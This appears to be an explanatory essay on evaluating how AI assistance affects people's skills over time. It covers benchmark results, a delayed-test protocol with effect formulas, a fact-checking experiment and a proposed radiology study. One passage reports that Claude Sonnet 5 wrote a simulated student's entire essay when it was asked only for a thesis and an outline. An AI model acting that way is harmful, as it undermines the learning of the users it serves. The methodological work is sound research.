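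One language model plays the user in each conversation, which lasts up to six turns, and another judges the transcript. Each metric has three scenarios, and each scenario has a teenage and an adult version. Testing ten models on all 809 metrics therefore takes 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked for a thesis and an outline, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended up writing the whole essay. On the four metrics that several outside experts reviewed, the automated judge agreed with the majority of the experts in 83.3% of cases.

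ImpactBench measures how models behave, not how they affect people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a metric on supporting users' agency doesn't show that anyone becomes more independent, and that six turns of conversation can't represent dependency or loss of skills. The simulated users also push the models to fail, so the failure rates don't indicate how often these failures occur in ordinary use.

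The scores could still become useful substitutes for experiments if someone showed that they predict effects on people. For example, some students could practise with a model prompted to do exercises for them, and others with the same model prompted to guide them. If the guided students later did better without AI, developers would have a reason to care about the learning metrics. That experiment needs a test of what people can do alone, and de Jong points out that even studies of repeated use tend to lack one.

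### Trattner's delayed test

Trattner proposes a protocol for such a test with people who use AI to check claims. Everyone first judges some claims without AI, as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assign each person to one of four kinds of practice.

| Practice | What people do |
|---|---|
| Answer-first AI | See the AI's verdict and explanation before recording a judgement |
| Evidence-first AI | See evidence and record a judgement, then see the same verdict and explanation |
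| Active practice | Check similar claims without AI |
| No additional practice | Spend the same time on something unrelated |

Participants then take a probe, a short test on new claims in which the AI is randomly on or off for people in the two AI groups. In the main test, for example 7 to 14 days later, everyone judges new claims without the AI or any equivalent. The researchers have to decide in advance whether people may use ordinary web search, because judging claims with sources and judging them without sources are different skills. At the end, the researchers give participants reliable corrections of any false claims they saw.

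If every group saw the same claims in the same phase, a harder set in the final test could be mistaken for a loss of skill. Trattner therefore recommends rotating sets of claims between phases. Some later claims should closely resemble the practice claims, and others should require different evidence or come from another subject, to show how far any learning extends.

The protocol yields two quantities. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) compares practice condition c with an alternative k:

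ETE(c, k) = E[Y_delayed(c) − Y_delayed(k)]

Y is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over people and claims. The Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) keeps the practice condition the same and changes only whether the tool is available:

TRC(c) = E[Y_probe(c, tool on) − Y_probe(c, tool off)]

The ETE measures the effect of earlier practice, and the TRC measures what the tool currently adds. If the AI is much better than any expert, the TRC will be large even for an expert who has lost no skill.

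Randomly switching access to the AI on and off during the probe makes the TRC a causal estimate. But in Trattner's own experiment on health claims, people had the AI for the first four probe claims and not for the last four, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the fall in accuracy.

The probe also gives people extra practice, some of it with the AI, which may change their results in the delayed test. To address this, Trattner proposes randomly excusing some people in every group from the probe and using their results to estimate the ETE. The TRC comes from the results of those who take the probe.

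### Why the comparison group matters

Trattner gives a hypothetical case in which delayed accuracy is 70% after practice with AI, 70% after active practice and 60% after no additional practice. In the probe, the tool adds 20 points. The two versions of the ETE are

ETE against active practice = 70 − 70 = 0 points

ETE against no additional practice = 70 − 60 = +10 points

Users get 20 extra points while they have the tool but later do no better than people who practised without it, which Trattner calls "verification on loan". Compared with people who had no additional practice, they show a 10-point gain in capability. Both comparisons are valid, and which one is relevant depends on what the tool replaces. A journalist who would otherwise check claims by hand gives up useful practice to use the AI, so the comparison with active practice applies. The 10-point gain is relevant for someone who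 would otherwise not check claims at all.

Neither figure shows whether people got better or worse than they were at the start. All three groups could have improved, or all three could have declined. To find out, researchers would need baseline and final tests of known relative difficulty.

A non-significant difference is also not enough to conclude that the ETE is zero. Trattner asks researchers to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, perhaps 5 points, and to claim equivalence only if a 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. An estimate of 0 with an interval from −8 to +8 would be inconclusive.

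### An experiment close to the protocol

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, ran a study with much the same structure. They recruited 961 US adults to judge news claims. One group received an AI verdict with supporting sources, another used the AI to explore evidence step by step, a third did its own searches, and a fourth read unrelated news. About ten days later, those who returned judged five new claims without the AI.

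| Practice | Accuracy just after practice | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration with AI | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Searching for themselves | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

For the AI verdict, the ETE is −0.6 points against unrelated news and −16.3 against searching. This is worse than the result for Trattner's hypothetical tool, since the AI groups did no better than people who had no practice. But the comparison with news is imprecise. The reported test implies a standard error of about 4 points, so a 95% interval would run from a loss of roughly 8 points to a gain of 7. The study therefore found no lasting benefit from the AI, but it doesn't rule one out.

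The advantage of searching is larger, but the evidence for it is weaker. Churina and colleagues added the search group later instead of randomly assigning people to all four groups, and only 45.8% of it returned, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. If the people who didn't return would have averaged 47% on the new claims, the whole search group would have averaged 60.8%, the same as people who had seen AI verdicts. That would require a 30-point gap between those who returned and those who didn't, which seems unlikely, but a smaller gap could account for part of the advantage.

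It is also unclear what the searchers were practising. They were allowed to use any website or tool they normally would, which could include a chatbot, and the researchers did not log what they used. People who had practised searching might also have searched during the final test, which they took at home. For this reason, Trattner recommends checking for outside help in remote studies.

### Adapting the protocol to explanations

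Trattner's two AI groups see the same explanation but see the verdict at different times, so comparing them can't show the explanation's effect. The design below adapts Trattner's protocol.

For several weeks, doctors could read archived X-rays with known diagnoses. Two groups would get the same AI advice, but only one would see the AI's heat maps. A third group would practise without AI, and a fourth would do no extra reading. The advice would be wrong in, say, 20% of cases, because without errors the study could detect a loss of skill but not overreliance. The errors would be equally common among easy and hard images.

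In the final test, participants would again work on new cases without AI. The ETE of the explanation would be the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups. Comparing them with the groups that had no AI would show whether either form of assistance was better than ordinary practice or no practice.

The probe could measure whether explanations create a lasting habit. For each case with advice, the researchers would randomly show or hide the heat map, regardless of what the doctor had seen during practice. The following figures are invented.

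| Wrong advice accepted in the probe | Practised with heat maps | Practised without heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map shown now | 60% | 50% |
| Heat map hidden now | 45% | 35% |

Seeing a heat map raises acceptance of wrong advice by 15 points in both groups. Practising with heat maps raises it by another 10 points, even when no map is on the screen. A single-session experiment would detect the first effect but miss the second, which is an interaction harm. If the second effect were close to zero, with a narrow interval, the single-session experiment would have been enough to measure overreliance. Some cases in the probe would also have no advice, to measure the TRC of the AI itself.

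Researchers have already tried parts of this design. Warren and colleagues varied both the explanations and the correctness of the AI's advice, and Shymanski and colleagues tested people after removing the explanations. The adaptation would combine these features and add the delay.

### Cost

Long studies can be inexpensive if laypeople can take part. Churina and colleagues paid $10 an hour, and the median session lasted 14 minutes. At that rate and length, 961 first sessions and 601 follow-ups would cost about $3,600. Doctors cost far more, and there may not be enough of them. Other experts can also be scarce; the merchant in the fraud experiment had only three analysts.

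Trattner does not recommend a standard sample size, since it depends on the people and the cases. As a rough illustration, suppose each person judges 16 final cases, average accuracy is 70%, and true accuracy typically varies by 10 points from person to person. To have an 80% chance of showing that two equally accurate groups differ by less than 5 points, researchers would need about 160 people per group in the final test. If 80% of participants returned, researchers would need to recruit 200 per group, or 800 for all four groups.

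*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which requires about 70% more participants than the usual 0.05 for the same chance of detecting an effect.

Researchers can save money by omitting the probe, as Trattner suggests for small studies, or by dropping a comparison group and accepting a narrower conclusion. They can also skip the delayed test for some tools, such as calculators. A delayed test is most useful when people use a tool often, could learn something from the task, will sometimes have to work without the tool, and could cause serious harm by making mistakes.

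### Dropout

Recruiting more people makes up for dropouts, but it doesn't fix the bias that arises when different kinds of people leave each group. This is a serious problem for studies of learning, because practice that teaches people something can be unpleasant. In the study by Churina and colleagues, participants rated the searchers' follow-up session 3.5 out of 5 on average, while every other set of sessions averaged at least 4.4.

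Trattner responds by defining the effect for everyone originally assigned to a group, including those who left. Researchers should report how many people returned from each group and recalculate the result under different assumptions about how the missing people would have done. If a modest difference in outcomes between those who left and those who returned would reverse the conclusion, the study is inconclusive.

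### Ethics

Researchers have to risk causing some harm in order to study it. They also have to withhold help that works, and when they plant errors, they deliberately give participants bad advice. Trattner argues that researchers should not withhold assistance during real high-stakes decisions when people would normally be entitled to it. They can use simulated or past cases instead, which is why the adaptation above uses archived X-rays. For studies of vulnerable people, such as users in a mental health crisis, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using simulated users and giving any human participants training, careful debriefing and feedback.

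Sometimes protecting participants makes the results harder to interpret. Churina and colleagues did not use their debriefings to tell people which claims were true, because they did not want feedback to affect the later test. Trattner says researchers should not keep the data clean by delaying a correction that people need. If they have to give it before the final test, they should give it to every group in the same way and count it as part of what the study tested.

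These precautions don't fully resolve the objection for professional skills. A few weeks of practice on archived images is unlikely to damage a radiologist's skills, but such a short study may also fail to reveal the harm. If a hospital already plans to introduce an AI, researchers could randomise which departments get explanations first and test everyone on archived cases at intervals. The study would add little risk to what the hospital already planned to do.

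### Platforms built for single sessions

Ibrahim and colleagues complain in their paper on interactive evaluation that current platforms mainly support single-session studies. They want shared tools that can follow people over long periods while protecting their privacy. Part of this need is easy to meet. Churina and colleagues embedded their AI in an ordinary online survey and contacted people again through a recruitment service. *WebXAII* (2025) describes free software for experiments on explanations. Its developers showed that the software could reproduce the maze experiments' procedure, including training and questionnaires.

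The maze experiments were short, though. A study of doctors at work would need access to hospital systems and months of records about identifiable people, which survey software does not provide. Employers and AI companies hold most of the data, so they would have to cooperate or run the studies themselves.

### Models that change before the study ends

The AI tested in a year-long study may be obsolete by the time the study ends. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites interviews with 16 practitioners who named as problems both rapidly changing models and changes in what people can do without the tool under study. Updating the model halfway through a trial can also make it impossible to say which version caused an effect.

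Researchers can keep the model from changing mid-study by fixing its version or by storing its answers in advance and showing everyone the same ones. Stored answers work well for explanations of a fixed set of X-rays, but less well for conversation, where the model has to respond to whatever the user asks.

A frozen model still becomes outdated, and whether that matters depends on the research question. A study of whether a particular chatbot is safe may stop being useful once that chatbot is replaced. But a new model doesn't change the result of a study on whether heat maps make doctors less careful when an AI is wrong 20% of the time, although it may make that error rate unrealistic. Running the study with two error rates, such as 20% and 5%, would give some idea of what to expect as models improve. However, each doctor has to read more cases when errors are rarer before researchers can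 measure overreliance.

New models can also affect the comparison groups. People who are supposed to practise without AI may use a chatbot at home. If 30% of them did, and it affected them as much as it affected the people assigned to use AI, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 7. Researchers can ask about outside use and monitor it during sessions, but they probably can't prevent it over a year.
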